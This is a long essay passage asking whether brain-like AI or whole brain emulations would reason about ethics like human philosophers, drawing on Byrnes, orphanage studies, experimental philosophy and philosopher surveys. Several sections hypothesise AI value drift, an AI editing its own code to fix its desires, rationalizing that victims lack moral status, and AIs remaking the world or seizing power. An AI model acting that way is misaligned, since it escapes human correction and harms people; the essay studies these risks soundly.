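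It is hard even to see how such drives could work. Suppose a woman feels bad because a friend is disappointed in her. Her knowledge that the friend is disappointed is in her cortex, in neurons whose role depends on what she has learned about friendship and this friend. Her brainstem contains a mechanism that can make her feel bad, but that mechanism has no direct access to this knowledge, and no gene can specify in advance which cortical neurons will contain it. Some indirect connection between the two must have evolved. A scream or a smiling face might be enough to start the process in infancy, but an adult can feel ashamed when she is alone and has no such cue.

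Neuroscientists have traced some simpler drives in animals. Byrnes mentions a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive after it has won several fights, and one in rats that increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Each seems to keep a running total of one kind of event. A 2016 study found neurons in the songbird brainstem that send what look like reward signals for singing well, specifically to the parts of the brain that control song. Byrnes doesn't know how the bird's brain judges the song. It might compare the sound with an innate template, or with one it forms by listening to adults.

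He expects the human social drives to be harder to understand than the cortex. In a discussion under his 2020 essay, he wrote that many of the differences between humans and rats outside the cortex serve our complicated social instincts. He expects most AI developers to put off understanding these instincts, because they could build a capable system without doing so. In 2025 he called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He also allows that people might try and fail to work out the circuits behind altruism, which could turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess".

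## Would a brain-like AI grown without a scan reason like a human philosopher?

Even if neuroscientists worked out the circuits behind sympathy and guilt, and engineers copied them into a machine along with the learning algorithms, the machine, unlike an emulated philosopher, would start with no knowledge.

A commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* proposed this route. The commenter sees philosophy as the process by which "messy" agents, which evolution has left with conflicting impulses, become more coherent. Builders could then make agents that are "messy in similar ways to us" and hope that they become coherent in similar ways, without having to write down a method for doing philosophy. The commenter thought that a decent high-level understanding of the brain's algorithms might be enough for this. Whether it would be depends on where people's conflicting impulses come from.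 Any that come from the algorithms would carry over to the machine, but someone would have to supply any that come from growing up among people.

### What would the upbringing have to include?

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that the right innate social drives and the right life experience would together produce an AI with prosocial goals. He doesn't think experience is enough without the drives, since people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results. He quotes an old essay in which Yudkowsky points out that human children are built to grow up kind if their parents are kind. An AI would respond the same way only if its designers had built it to.

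The upbringing the AI needs therefore depends on what its drives respond to. Human drives respond over many years to a body, the adults who look after it, speech and other children.

The machine would need a body or some substitute for one, since a drive to avoid pain does nothing in a system that can't be hurt. Limited movement or senses may be enough. Some people who are born unable to move their limbs become excellent thinkers, and Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language through touch and went on to write about politics. A simulated body in a virtual house might be good enough for learning to think, but it is less clear that it would be good enough for ethics, because many moral concepts concern things that happen to bodies, such as injury, exhaustion and death. A machine that its owners could restore from a backup might use the word "death" correctly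 without understanding why people mind dying so much.

The best evidence about caregivers comes from children who had too little care. In the early 2000s the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, assessed 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months who lived in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children in shifts. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families, which the project recruited and supported, and compared both groups with local children who had never lived in an institution. At four and a half, the average IQ was 73 among the children assigned to stay, 81 in the foster group and 109 among the local children. At three and a half, about 18 per cent of the children assigned to stay had a secure attachment to a caregiver, against 49 per cent of the foster group. At about twelve, boys from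 the foster group showed fewer callous and unemotional traits than boys who had been assigned to stay, but the researchers found no such difference among girls.

These children presumably had ordinary human drives and learning algorithms, and random assignment makes it likely that the placement caused the differences between the two groups. Human algorithms in a bad enough environment therefore don't reliably produce an ordinary human mind, which is why the second premise has to mention the upbringing. The study is less useful for deciding what builders should provide, because institutions withheld many things at once, including conversation, touch and an adult who came when a child cried, and nobody knows which of them a machine would need. Timing seems to matter too, since children who reached a foster family before the age of about two did better. If builders copied the ages at which each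 part of the brain learns fastest, a machine could also benefit less from care that came late.

Children can teach each other a surprising amount. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in Managua in the late 1970s, pupils who had no common language began to invent one, and younger arrivals developed it into a full sign language. Brain-like AIs raised together might also teach each other a good deal, and they would all think at the same speed. But the pupils in Managua developed their own language even though their teachers were trying to teach them Spanish. AIs raised together might likewise develop their own idea of fairness, so their builders would probably want humans to help raise them.

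### Could recordings do most of the work?

Interacting with humans would slow such an AI down. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips operate roughly ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, the machine could think a thousand times faster than a person and get through twenty years of experience in a week. He warns that the true figure could be much lower or higher. At a thousand times human speed, a person's two-second pause before answering a question would be equivalent to about half an hour for the machine.

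Engineers could slow the machine down for conversations, but 5,000 hours of conversation would then take seven months, and they would probably need several attempts before a machine turned out well. Byrnes worries that a team that insisted on slowing down would fall behind teams that had persuaded themselves it was unnecessary. Alternatively, ten copies of the machine might each talk to a different person for an hour, after which engineers would merge what they had learned. Byrnes thinks this could be nearly as good as ten hours in a row, but it assumes that engineers would know how to merge ten sets of changes to a brain-like network, which nobody has had a chance to try.

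Byrnes therefore suggests the machine could learn mostly by watching people, for example on YouTube. He thinks educated people in Western countries overrate explicit teaching, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that adults in most societies rarely teach children directly. Children instead watch, decide what to pay attention to and practise later on their own. Videos can run at any speed, and people can label them. For example, they could mark which characters deserve admiration, on the theory that people copy those they admire. Parents can't control whom a teenager admires in this way. Byrnes isn't sure any of this would work, and he doesn't expect it to replace live interaction entirely.

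An experiment with infants gives some reason for doubt. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to American nine-month-olds and play with them over twelve sessions. Afterwards the infants could distinguish two Mandarin speech sounds that English speakers tend to confuse. Infants who instead saw or heard recordings of the same speakers with the same books and toys showed no sign of having learned the difference. Perhaps a live person holds an infant's attention better, in which case builders could solve the problem by making the machine more interested in screens. But if infants learn because someone responds to what they do, a recording can't replace that person, however fast it is played.

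Text and video could plausibly supply most of the machine's vocabulary, history and science, along with a great many examples of people treating each other well and badly. Language models already discuss ethics fluently after learning mainly from text. But recordings can't react to the learner. A machine that had only watched people would never have broken a promise and had to face the person it let down, or heard someone refute an argument it was proud of. These experiences seem closer to philosophy than most of what it would learn from recordings. A reasonable plan might therefore use recordings for nearly everything else and save the slow hours with humans for quarrels, apologies and arguments.

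### Does the upbringing wear off?

Byrnes doubts that the effects of a good childhood would last long in a brain-like AI. The AI would keep learning after its builders deployed it, as children do when they move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. As a first approximation, he advises builders to ignore childhood and assume that the AI will settle into whatever ways of thinking fit its innate drives and its environment.

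Twin studies are the usual evidence for this kind of claim about humans. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in some attitude, researchers attribute the extra likeness to genes. The results for moral attitudes conflict. In *Testing Heritability of Moral Foundations* (2022), Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates analysed answers from two samples of twins, 2,020 people in all, about how much considerations such as harm, loyalty and purity matter to them. They estimated heritability at 49 per cent for the group of concerns that includes harm and fairness, and at 66 per cent for the group that includes loyalty, authority and purity. But in 2017 Kevin Smith and colleagues had found little evidence that such attitudes are heritable, and had found that the same person's answers changed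 considerably over time.

Even the higher figures are of little use to builders, because heritability measures how much of the variation within a sample is associated with genetic variation. The number of legs people have is hardly heritable, because nearly everyone has genes for two and most of the exceptions are due to accidents. A twin study would also fail to detect a social drive that all humans shared equally. And twins in the same sample have usually grown up in the same country with similar schools, so comparing them can't show what a radically different upbringing would do.

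Byrnes qualifies his advice by pointing out that people from different religions and cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life. He mentions feral children and Romanian orphanages as more extreme cases. With unlimited time, people might drift towards whichever culture suited their temperament. But he expects an AI to take irreversible actions quickly, and it could also edit its own code to make its childhood desires permanent. Someone who consulted a brain-like AI about ethics in its first year would get the views it had been brought up with, even if it might have reached different ones after a thousand years.

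### What do people of different cultures agree on?

If the brain's algorithms mostly determine how people make philosophical judgments, people from very different societies should react alike to philosophical examples. Experimental philosophers, who put such examples to ordinary people, have tested this for more than twenty years. They began with Gettier cases, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, such as one in which someone reads the right time off a stopped clock. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported in 2001 that 26 per cent of Western students at an American university said the person in a Gettier case had knowledge, against 57 per cent of students of East Asian background. If that difference had held up, a central example in the theory of knowledge would have depended on a local habit of judgment. But the second group had only 23 students, and several later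 teams failed to reproduce the difference.

In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Edouard Machery and colleagues then tested the intuition more widely, giving people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States stories in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In all four countries people tended to deny that this was knowledge, and the team suggested that an innate and universal "core folk epistemology" might be responsible. They later tested people at 24 sites and in 17 languages, and again found the intuition to be widespread.

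People in different countries partly agree about trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "loop" version, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In the "footbridge" version, someone has to push a man off a bridge into its path. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 volunteers from 42 countries in 2020. On average, 81 per cent accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. People in every country ranked the three in that order, and the team concluded that basic cognitive processes explain the order better than cultural norms do. The percentages varied a good deal between countries. People were less willing to sacrifice someone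 in places where it is hard to leave one's friends and find new ones, perhaps because being seen to approve of such a sacrifice has worse consequences for them there.

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, argued in 2019 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly robust across demographic groups. He cited 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery replied that this gave a badly misleading picture of the research, since many studies do find differences. In 2004, they and two colleagues had published one of the best known, about what names refer to. They asked students to imagine that most people have heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but that he actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. When one of these people uses the name "Gödel", is she talking about the thief or about the man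 who proved the theorem? American students chose the thief a little over half the time, and students in Hong Kong about a third of the time. Later studies have also found this difference.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Knobe looks for contrasts between cases that people draw everywhere, as they do when they rank the three trolley cases in the same order. Stich and Machery look at how many people in each place give a particular answer, which does vary. Knobe's kind of agreement is more relevant to a brain-like AI, because a machine that drew the same contrasts as people would reason recognisably like them even if it were stricter or more lenient than average. However, someone who wanted its verdict on a particular case would also need to know how strict it was.

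### What do philosophers disagree on?

The proposal is to have a machine think about these questions for a long time, so professional philosophers are a closer comparison than ordinary people, who answer in a minute or two. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from October 2020 that invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,785 completed it. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and the table combines the two. "Other" includes people who were undecided, rejected the question or preferred a different view.

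| Question | Leading answer | Main alternative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes, 39% | Take one box, 31% | 30% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes (moral realism), 62% | No, 26% | 12% |
| Trolley, switch case | Divert it, 63% | Don't, 13% | 23% |
| Trolley, footbridge case | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% | 22% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible, 48% | Only animal products are, 27%; neither is, 18% | 10% |

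On Newcomb's problem, 56 per cent of those who picked a side took both boxes, which is close to Dai's estimate of half. About two in five respondents either skipped the question or said they didn't know it well enough. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a discussion of the figures on the forum LessWrong, lists 17 groups in which one-boxers were at least as common as two-boxers. They include virtue ethicists, by 112 to 100, and people with communitarian political views, by 84 to 67. Communitarianism has no obvious bearing on Newcomb's problem. The link might reflect temperament or where people studied, and with so many groups to compare, some of these leads could easily be due to chance.

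Training doesn't seem to lead philosophers to agree, even on an everyday question such as whether eating meat is acceptable. About 45 per cent of all respondents rejected eating meat, compared with 49 per cent of specialists in normative ethics, the study of which acts are right. All these figures come from a particular intellectual culture. Four in five respondents belonged to the analytic tradition, the questionnaire left out non-Western traditions, and Bourget and Chalmers warn that those who replied were not a random sample of the philosophers invited.

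The survey also gives some idea of how much philosophers change their minds. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, Bourget and Chalmers found that support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points. The largest shift, of 5.9 points, was towards refusing to divert the trolley. These are net changes, so fifty people moving one way and fifty the other would show up as no movement, but Bourget and Chalmers take them to confirm that philosophers don't often change their views. Whole departments often moved differently from the individuals in them. For example, departments shifted towards the view that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience, while people who took both surveys shifted slightly away from it. Much of the difference is due to younger staff, who learned their philosophy in a later period. This is some evidence that a philosopher's education has a lasting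 effect on the conclusions they reach by reflection.

### Would a machine share what people share?

People in 42 countries rank three trolley cases in the same order, which supports the premise that human-like intuitions come from human algorithms. Something these people share probably explains the agreement, and the way their brains learn is an obvious candidate. But they also all had human bodies and human childhoods. Long before they heard of trolleys, they had pushed people and been pushed, and they knew that shoving a stranger feels different from pulling a lever. If the ranking comes from this experience, a machine that grew up without a body could have perfect copies of the algorithms and still see no difference between the bridge case and the switch case.

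Some human intuitions should depend less on a normal upbringing than others. Any creature that acts on its beliefs will sometimes be right by luck, and will do better if it learns not to rely on methods that were right only by luck. A brain-like AI would therefore have reason to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses even if it grew up alone in a simulated house. It would have much less reason to develop human ideas about pushing people, making promises or saving face. If this is right, the AI would be most human-like in its theory of knowledge and least human-like in its ethics, even though ethics is where people most want it to resemble them.

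Byrnes describes two arguments that builders might give for trusting such a machine. The easy one is that it falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of humans is true of it. He thinks builders almost certainly won't be able to use this argument, because the machine will have imperfectly copied drives and an unusual childhood, and might have ten times as many neurons as would fit in a human skull. They would then need a much harder argument, for which they would have to explain exactly how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions and work out what the machine's combination will produce. He compares the missing explanation to a textbook that nobody has written.

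Human disagreement makes the task easier in one way. If 22 per cent of philosophers would push the man off the bridge, a machine that would push him is hardly alien. Anyone who wants a typical human or a kindred mind, rather than a copy of one person, only needs a machine whose views fall within the range that thoughtful people hold, and on most questions that range is wide.

But a machine could be within the human range on each question and outside it overall. Many people might share each of its verdicts on pigs, lying, punishment and the value of future generations, even though no one had ever held all four together or could see why anyone would. Some unusual combinations are discoveries. Jeremy Bentham's views must have looked odd to his neighbours, but people could recognise them as the result of thinking because they could follow his reasoning. Testers would therefore have to look at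 how the machine reaches its conclusions as well as at the conclusions.

### How could anyone check?

Testers would learn very little from checking whether the machine answers thought experiments such as the stopped clock and the trolley as people do. If it had learned partly from text, it would have read about both cases and about what most people say about them. Even if its builders had removed every mention, success on familiar cases would be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Bourget and Chalmers looked for the ten answers that best predict a philosopher's other answers, and found that together they account for only 11.9 per cent of the variation. So if a machine matched a philosopher on those ten questions, testers would still know little about its views on the rest.

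Testers would do better to write new cases and vary them one feature at a time. In one version of a story, a speaker might lie. In the next, the same words might be true in a sense the speaker knows the listener will miss, and in a third the speaker might say nothing. People's disapproval varies between such versions, and testers could check whether the machine's varies in the same way. Because people differ in their judgments, testers would have to compare the machine with the spread of human answers, not only the average. This method works only for cases people already react to. In the thread under his post, Dai asked how an AI could get the right intuitions about completely new situations, in which humans have no intuitions either. Surveys can't answer that question, although such situations are where the machine would be most useful.

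The testers could also watch how the machine changes its mind. They could give it an argument that its verdicts on two cases conflict, then see whether it gives up one of the verdicts or adds an exception to the principle, and whether it holds out longer on some subjects than on others. The commenter who discussed the grey raven with Dai thought that most people faced with a paradox feel both intuitions and are puzzled because they conflict. If a machine took both of Newcomb's boxes and couldn't see why anyone would hesitate, it would give the most popular answer among philosophers but wouldn't share their puzzlement.

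Characteristic faults in human reasoning would also be useful in such a test. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts, and that it affects professional philosophers about as much as anyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers said they accepted afterwards. A machine that showed the same effect would probably be reasoning in a human way. Its owners might not want this, since the order of examples shouldn't affect a conclusion about the ethics of animal experiments. On this point, a machine couldn't pass both a test of likeness to humans and a test of good philosophy.

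None of these tests lasts long enough to show where a year of reflection would lead. To learn that, the builders of a brain-like AI could raise twenty machines from the same code, with different languages and teachers, and see whether they came to disagree about as much as people do. Someone who copies a single adult couldn't do this. If all twenty reached the same view about pigs, or if they couldn't agree about the stopped clock, something would be wrong with the algorithms or the upbringing. To find out which parts of a childhood are necessary, the builders would have to leave some out. They would then be deliberately depriving machines that Byrnes expects to be conscious whether or not anyone wants them to be, whereas the researchers in Bucharest studied children who were already living in institutions.

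## How could each kind of system come to diverge from human values?

Builders who raised twenty machines and compared them might learn that something had gone wrong, but they would still have to find out what. The case for a brain-like AI assumes that small errors in the model don't change the conclusions it reaches on reflection. This is probably true for some errors, since people reach recognisable moral views despite bad schools, long illnesses and large differences in temperament. But other errors grow with time or weaken the feelings that moral reasoning starts from. A whole brain emulation could also diverge, because it can contain errors too, and even a perfect one would live in conditions that no person has experienced.

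### What an emulation might lack

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, was damaged before they were sixteen months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal basic mental abilities, but they stole, lied, showed no remorse and reasoned poorly about moral problems. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly, but they usually still know the social rules and can explain them.

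Two patients can't establish a general rule, but the contrast suggests how the same fault might affect different designs. An emulated philosopher whose prefrontal cortex worked badly would probably resemble the adult patients, because the scan would include her knowledge of how people ought to behave. She could give a good lecture on honesty and then lie about her results. A brain-like AI that had the fault from the start might never understand honesty.

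The fault can be subtler than missing tissue. Dopamine helps the brain learn from reward, and some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate it. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients with the disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that about 17 per cent of those who took these drugs had a compulsion such as gambling, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't. Someone with a gambling compulsion can still hold a normal conversation, so a short test might not detect a similar fault in an emulation.

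*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) similarly points out that people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences measurably affect memory and emotion. The author therefore expects that an emulation whose synapses changed by slightly wrong rules would stay coherent but come to differ from the original person, much as long-term drug use changes people. It might also enter states that no living brain can reach, with unpredictable results. Byrnes's examples of slow chemical signals show how easily builders could miss part of such a rule.

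### Filling the gaps with machine learning

If builders couldn't measure how a person's neurons change over days and weeks, they might train a machine-learning system to supply the missing part. They would have good data on what neurons do within a few seconds but very little on anything slower, so they could fit the fast behaviour closely, then adjust the slow part until the emulation remembered conversations, learned new skills and did well on tests.

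Many different learning rules would pass those tests. Competence is easy to score, so finding a rule that makes the emulation learn competently is much easier than finding the one by which this particular person learned. For the first thirty seconds, the emulation would think almost exactly as she did. After that, the substitute rule would start to determine which experiences had a lasting effect on it. The emulation would keep her old memories, but after a year much of what it believed would have come through a process that was never part of any human brain.

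Suppose the substitute rule makes her trust in simple principles grow by 0.1 per cent a day. Nobody could detect this after a day or a week, but after a year of compounding her trust would be 44 per cent higher. If errors of the same size went up or down at random, most would cancel out, and the typical change after a year would be only about 2 per cent. The size of the change therefore depends mostly on whether the errors all push in the same direction. Real brains also have processes that pull connections back towards their normal strength. These might stop the growth, but the builders would have to copy them too.

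If an emulated philosopher's values changed, her friends might not notice. She would tell the same jokes, and if they asked why she had stopped worrying about the welfare of pigs, she would have an argument ready. She would probably see the change as progress, as people generally do when study alters their opinions. Human philosophers change their minds too, so the change wouldn't prove that the emulation was faulty. Without the living original for comparison, nobody could reliably tell whether her values had drifted or she had learned something.

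One defender of emulation research argues that builders can check their progress by testing an emulated mouse against real mice and then moving on to monkeys. These tests should catch a learning rule that makes a mouse forget a maze or a monkey attack its companions. But mice and monkeys don't revise their opinions in response to arguments, so the tests would not cover the ability that a philosopher needs most.

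Gap-filling also weakens the reason for trusting an emulation, which is that every part of it came from a human being. Each part that the builders trained instead would need a separate argument that it was safe, as it would in any other AI.

### A faithful copy in unfamiliar conditions

Even if the emulation thought and learned exactly as the philosopher would have, it would still live inside a computer, among people who lived at a different speed.

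At first the difference would probably be small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, whose estimates were made with a lot of help from the AI model Claude, suggests that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. A detailed simulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and some 20,000 graphics processors have to finish each update before any can start the next. The calculations alone would take about 11 microseconds per update. At five times human speed, each update has 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the processors to communicate, but at ten times it has only 10, which is too few even for the calculations.

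Even at five times human speed, an emulated person would live through five years while her friends lived through one. An hour's visit from a friend would take five hours of her time, with long gaps between sentences. If she spent most of her time alone or with other emulations, she might lose touch with what people outside thought and cared about. Long isolation can seriously disturb ordinary people, and a faithful copy of one would be no more resistant to it.

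Her owners could also change her views without altering her. They could start a hundred copies from the same backup and give each a different set of readings. If ten concluded that the owners' business was ethical, the owners could keep those ten, delete the rest and repeat this with the next question. Every surviving copy would be a faithful emulation who had reasoned honestly, yet after several rounds the survivors might hold views that few of the deleted copies would have accepted. The expense would limit this at first. The same author estimates that one per cent of the world's AI computing power would run about fifty emulations at a time in 2027.

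A thief could do more harm than an owner, because the thief could repeatedly threaten a stolen copy of an emulation or try to persuade it, and the copy would not remember the earlier attempts. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think that developing the technology in the open would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are bound to remain insecure. They tentatively favour openness, because some arguments suggest that good security is possible.

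An emulated philosopher's values might also change if she could edit her own program. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon says that emulation is "not a stable resting point", though it may help people build safe AI. An emulation would have good reasons to improve her memory or concentration, especially if other people were building more capable machines. But if a daily pill can change someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could change it much more. After each edit, the altered philosopher would decide whether it had been a good idea, so she might accept twenty small changes in a row and end up with values she would have found repellent at the start.

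Power would make an emulated person's mistakes harder to correct. *Whole brain emulation*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that digital people wouldn't age or die, so their existence could fix a society's values for a very long time, at worst under a stable totalitarian government. The guide is more hopeful about interpretation, because people have so much experience understanding human minds that they might find an emulation easier to interpret than another kind of AI. They might notice that she had become evasive or self-important, for example, as they would with a colleague. But they might still be unable to remove her from power, just as people can't always remove politicians in whom they notice the same faults.

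A faithful copy therefore deserves about as much trust as people would give the original with the same powers, and few people would trust any living philosopher with those powers.

### Copying the social instincts

Byrnes proposes finding out how human social instincts work and building them into a brain-like AI. Some humans are kind and try to make the future better, so he reasons that a machine sufficiently like them could be kind too. The builders would have to copy whatever in the hypothalamus and brainstem makes other people's feelings matter to us.

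Those areas can't read learned thoughts directly, so how a woman could feel ashamed when she is alone is a puzzle. Byrnes proposed a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). A baby's brainstem detects other people from simple cues such as faces and voices. Another part of the brain learns to predict when that detector will respond, and eventually signals that a person is present even when the child is only thinking of someone. The child also learns to associate signs of pain, such as a wince, with her own experience of it. When she later thinks of her brother wincing, she feels a faint version of the pain while the predictor signals that a person is present. Together, these are enough for an innate circuit to treat the pain as someone else's and make her feel bad about it.

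In two November 2025 essays on social drives, Byrnes describes what such a circuit might reward. "Sympathy reward" makes people feel good when someone they like seems happy and bad when that person suffers. "Approval reward" makes them feel good when someone they like seems pleased with them. Because people can imagine a friend's opinion, approval reward can influence them even when they are alone, and many come to take pride in honesty that nobody will ever discover. This is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists have not found the whole circuit in any animal.

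By Byrnes's latest estimate, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, finishing would take centuries, although the builders of an AI wouldn't need every group. He would like a complete human connectome to show which groups to study first, and thinks a basic one might exist by 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short. It wouldn't show which cells produce compassion, so researchers would still need a good theory. He expects the whole effort to fail, but thinks the alternatives are likely to fail as well.

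Even a correct copy would have human faults. People can avoid the discomfort of sympathy by helping whoever is suffering or by thinking about something else. Many people eat bacon without thinking of the pig, though they would hate to watch it die. The circuit that Byrnes describes also works in reverse towards enemies, making their suffering enjoyable. A builder would want to leave that part out, but nobody knows whether doing so would damage compassion or the sense of justice.

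Dai suggested that near misses could be worse than complete failures. An AI with no interest in people might kill them all, but it would have no reason to keep them alive in misery. He argued that designs that cause something worse than extinction are probably close to the good ones, so people who aim at a good design are more likely to hit a terrible one by accident. He thought the risk was higher for designs that are related to uploading, or that extract their values from humans automatically, than for an AI whose values people wrote by hand. Someone else in the discussion did not find this obvious. Byrnes's circuit gives one reason to take Dai's claim seriously, because the same machinery can produce compassion or spite depending on whether it classes someone as a friend.

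Byrnes answers some of the pessimism by comparing such an AI to the next generation of humans. Parents can't predict what their grandchildren will decide, but they don't see that as a failure. They try to pass on a good disposition and leave the rest to the grandchildren. A critic replied that people can be relaxed about their grandchildren because they know the grandchildren will be human, and that making a new mind with values people would like is a different problem. The critic seems right. The comparison helps only after the builders have copied the human drives well enough, which is in doubt.

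### Clever people without social feeling

Psychopathy already shows what happens in humans when the drives are weak and everything else works. It is a set of personality traits that includes shallow emotion, a lack of guilt and a readiness to manipulate others. In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of 11,497 adults from the general population and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopathic. The figure depended heavily on the test, and was 1.2 per cent in studies that used the interview-based checklist many specialists regard as the best measure.

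Psychopathy has little to do with intelligence. When Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined the research in 2019, they found that people with more psychopathic traits scored only slightly lower on intelligence tests. Plenty of psychopaths reason as well as anyone else.

Psychopaths often know what other people consider wrong. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to a small group of psychopathic offenders and found that their verdicts followed the same pattern as those of other offenders and people with no criminal record. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. But in 2012 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that some psychopathic prisoners were more willing than other prisoners to approve of harming one person to save several.

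These studies are good evidence that general reasoning doesn't supply social feeling by itself. The people studied had human brains and had spent their lives among other humans, yet they still lacked normal social feeling. The studies are weaker evidence about what such people would conclude after years of philosophy, since nobody has followed any of them through it. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, whereas an AI might lack sympathy completely.

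Societies cope with a small minority of psychopaths partly because everyone else can disapprove of them, refuse to deal with them or lock them up. But if one brain-like AI had the same defect and its owners made a million copies, there might be no majority of normal machines to restrain them.

### Good drives and a bad education

Aristotle presumably had ordinary human drives, and few people have been better at philosophy, yet he argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. His society depended on slaves, and respectable people took slavery for granted. His case suggests that correct drives and plenty of reflection may not be enough to produce good values.

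A brain-like AI could go wrong in a similar way without anyone intending it. Suppose its builders copy approval reward correctly, and it spends its early years with employees of the company that owns it. They are warm when it is helpful and a little cold when it questions the company's plans. It comes to care what they think, and feels something like shame when it considers a conclusion that would embarrass them. If someone later asks it whether a company may own a conscious machine, it will sincerely find the arguments in favour somewhat more convincing than those against, even though its drives have worked exactly as they do in people.

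A reverse-engineered upload would avoid much of this danger, because its learned content would come from someone who had already grown up. But if the builders got its innate drives wrong, it would have that person's memories with different motives. For example, it might remember loving its children but no longer want to call them, and be puzzled by the change.

### Too fast or too large

A brain-like AI might run much faster than an emulation, because its builders could leave out the biological detail that slows emulations. At Byrnes's rough figure of a thousand times human speed, a half-second smile would seem to the AI to last about eight minutes. A drive that responds to changes in faces and voices would then have little to respond to, and the AI might come to see people as part of the background rather than as companions.

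The AI would get quicker reactions from other AIs than from humans. Approval reward would then make it care most about the opinions of those it spent its time with, as it does in teenagers. Its idea of decent behaviour might start out human and then change with the habits of a group of AIs. The group would have a thousand subjective years to develop those habits for every calendar year.

Size could cause a different problem, even if the machine's drives were identical to a human's. A machine with ten times as many neurons as a person might be much better at finding ways to satisfy those drives. People escape the pain of sympathy clumsily, by changing the subject or telling themselves that the victims deserved it. A more intelligent mind could construct a convincing theory on which the victims had no moral status, and the relief it felt on believing the theory would reward it for doing so.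 The drives would fail because they evolved in minds that were less able to rationalize.

### Why drives matter more for philosophy than for engineering

If an AI with weak sympathy designs a bridge, its lack of sympathy will rarely affect the calculations, and inspectors can check whether the bridge is strong enough. But in ethics, feelings are part of the evidence, because someone who seeks a reflective equilibrium tests principles against what seems acceptable to them, which depends largely on their drives.

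A machine might enjoy pleasing people slightly more than humans do and mind deception slightly less. Suppose someone asks it whether a care home may let a confused widow use a program that imitates her dead husband. She believes he is alive and is happier than she has been for years. Most people would want her to be happy but would also feel that something was wrong. The machine would be more drawn to making her happy than they are, and less troubled by the deception.

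Like a good philosopher, it then looks for a principle that explains its judgements. It finds that "what matters is how people feel" explains all of them except its faint discomfort about the widow. Since the principle is simple and fits so many other cases, the machine decides that the discomfort is a prejudice and discards it. Through steps that are each reasonable given the one before, it goes on to conclude that truth has value only as a means to good feelings, and eventually recommends comforting illusions for everyone.

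The discomfort was just strong enough in a typical person to survive the conflict with the principle. In the machine it may have been only a fifth weaker, but it did not survive. Reflection can therefore turn a small difference in feeling into a complete difference in doctrine, because making views consistent requires giving some of them up.

Reflection can also repair such damage. The machine's dislike of deception in other cases, such as fraud, might make it reconsider. It would also know that most humans object to deceiving the widow, and could treat their objection as a sign that it had missed something, as a colour-blind person learns to ask others whether a tie matches a shirt. But the machine would have to suspect its own feelings, and a strong argument that the humans were wrong would give it a reason to trust them instead. Small errors in drives will probably do little harm where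 many intuitions support the same answer, and more where the answer depends on one feeling that barely outweighs opposing considerations.

### Can slightly alien motives be safe?

Carlsmith takes a more hopeful view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025). The essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs strange drives, and that a powerful AI with such drives would remake the world into something worthless to humans. Carlsmith thinks AIs may well turn out strange, and accepts that it would be disastrous to let one reshape the entire future according to slightly wrong values. But he wants people to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power instead, and he thinks such AIs can be safe with larger errors in their values.

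He explains this by comparing two uses of the concept of a cat. An image classifier with an odd concept of a cat may still recognise nearly every cat in photographs it has never seen. If someone used the same concept to generate the most cat-like image possible, the result might look nothing like a cat, because the search would favour images that the concept wrongly rates as cat-like. Following a rule such as "don't lie" is more like recognising cats, so he thinks an AI guided by schmonesty could still be trustworthy.

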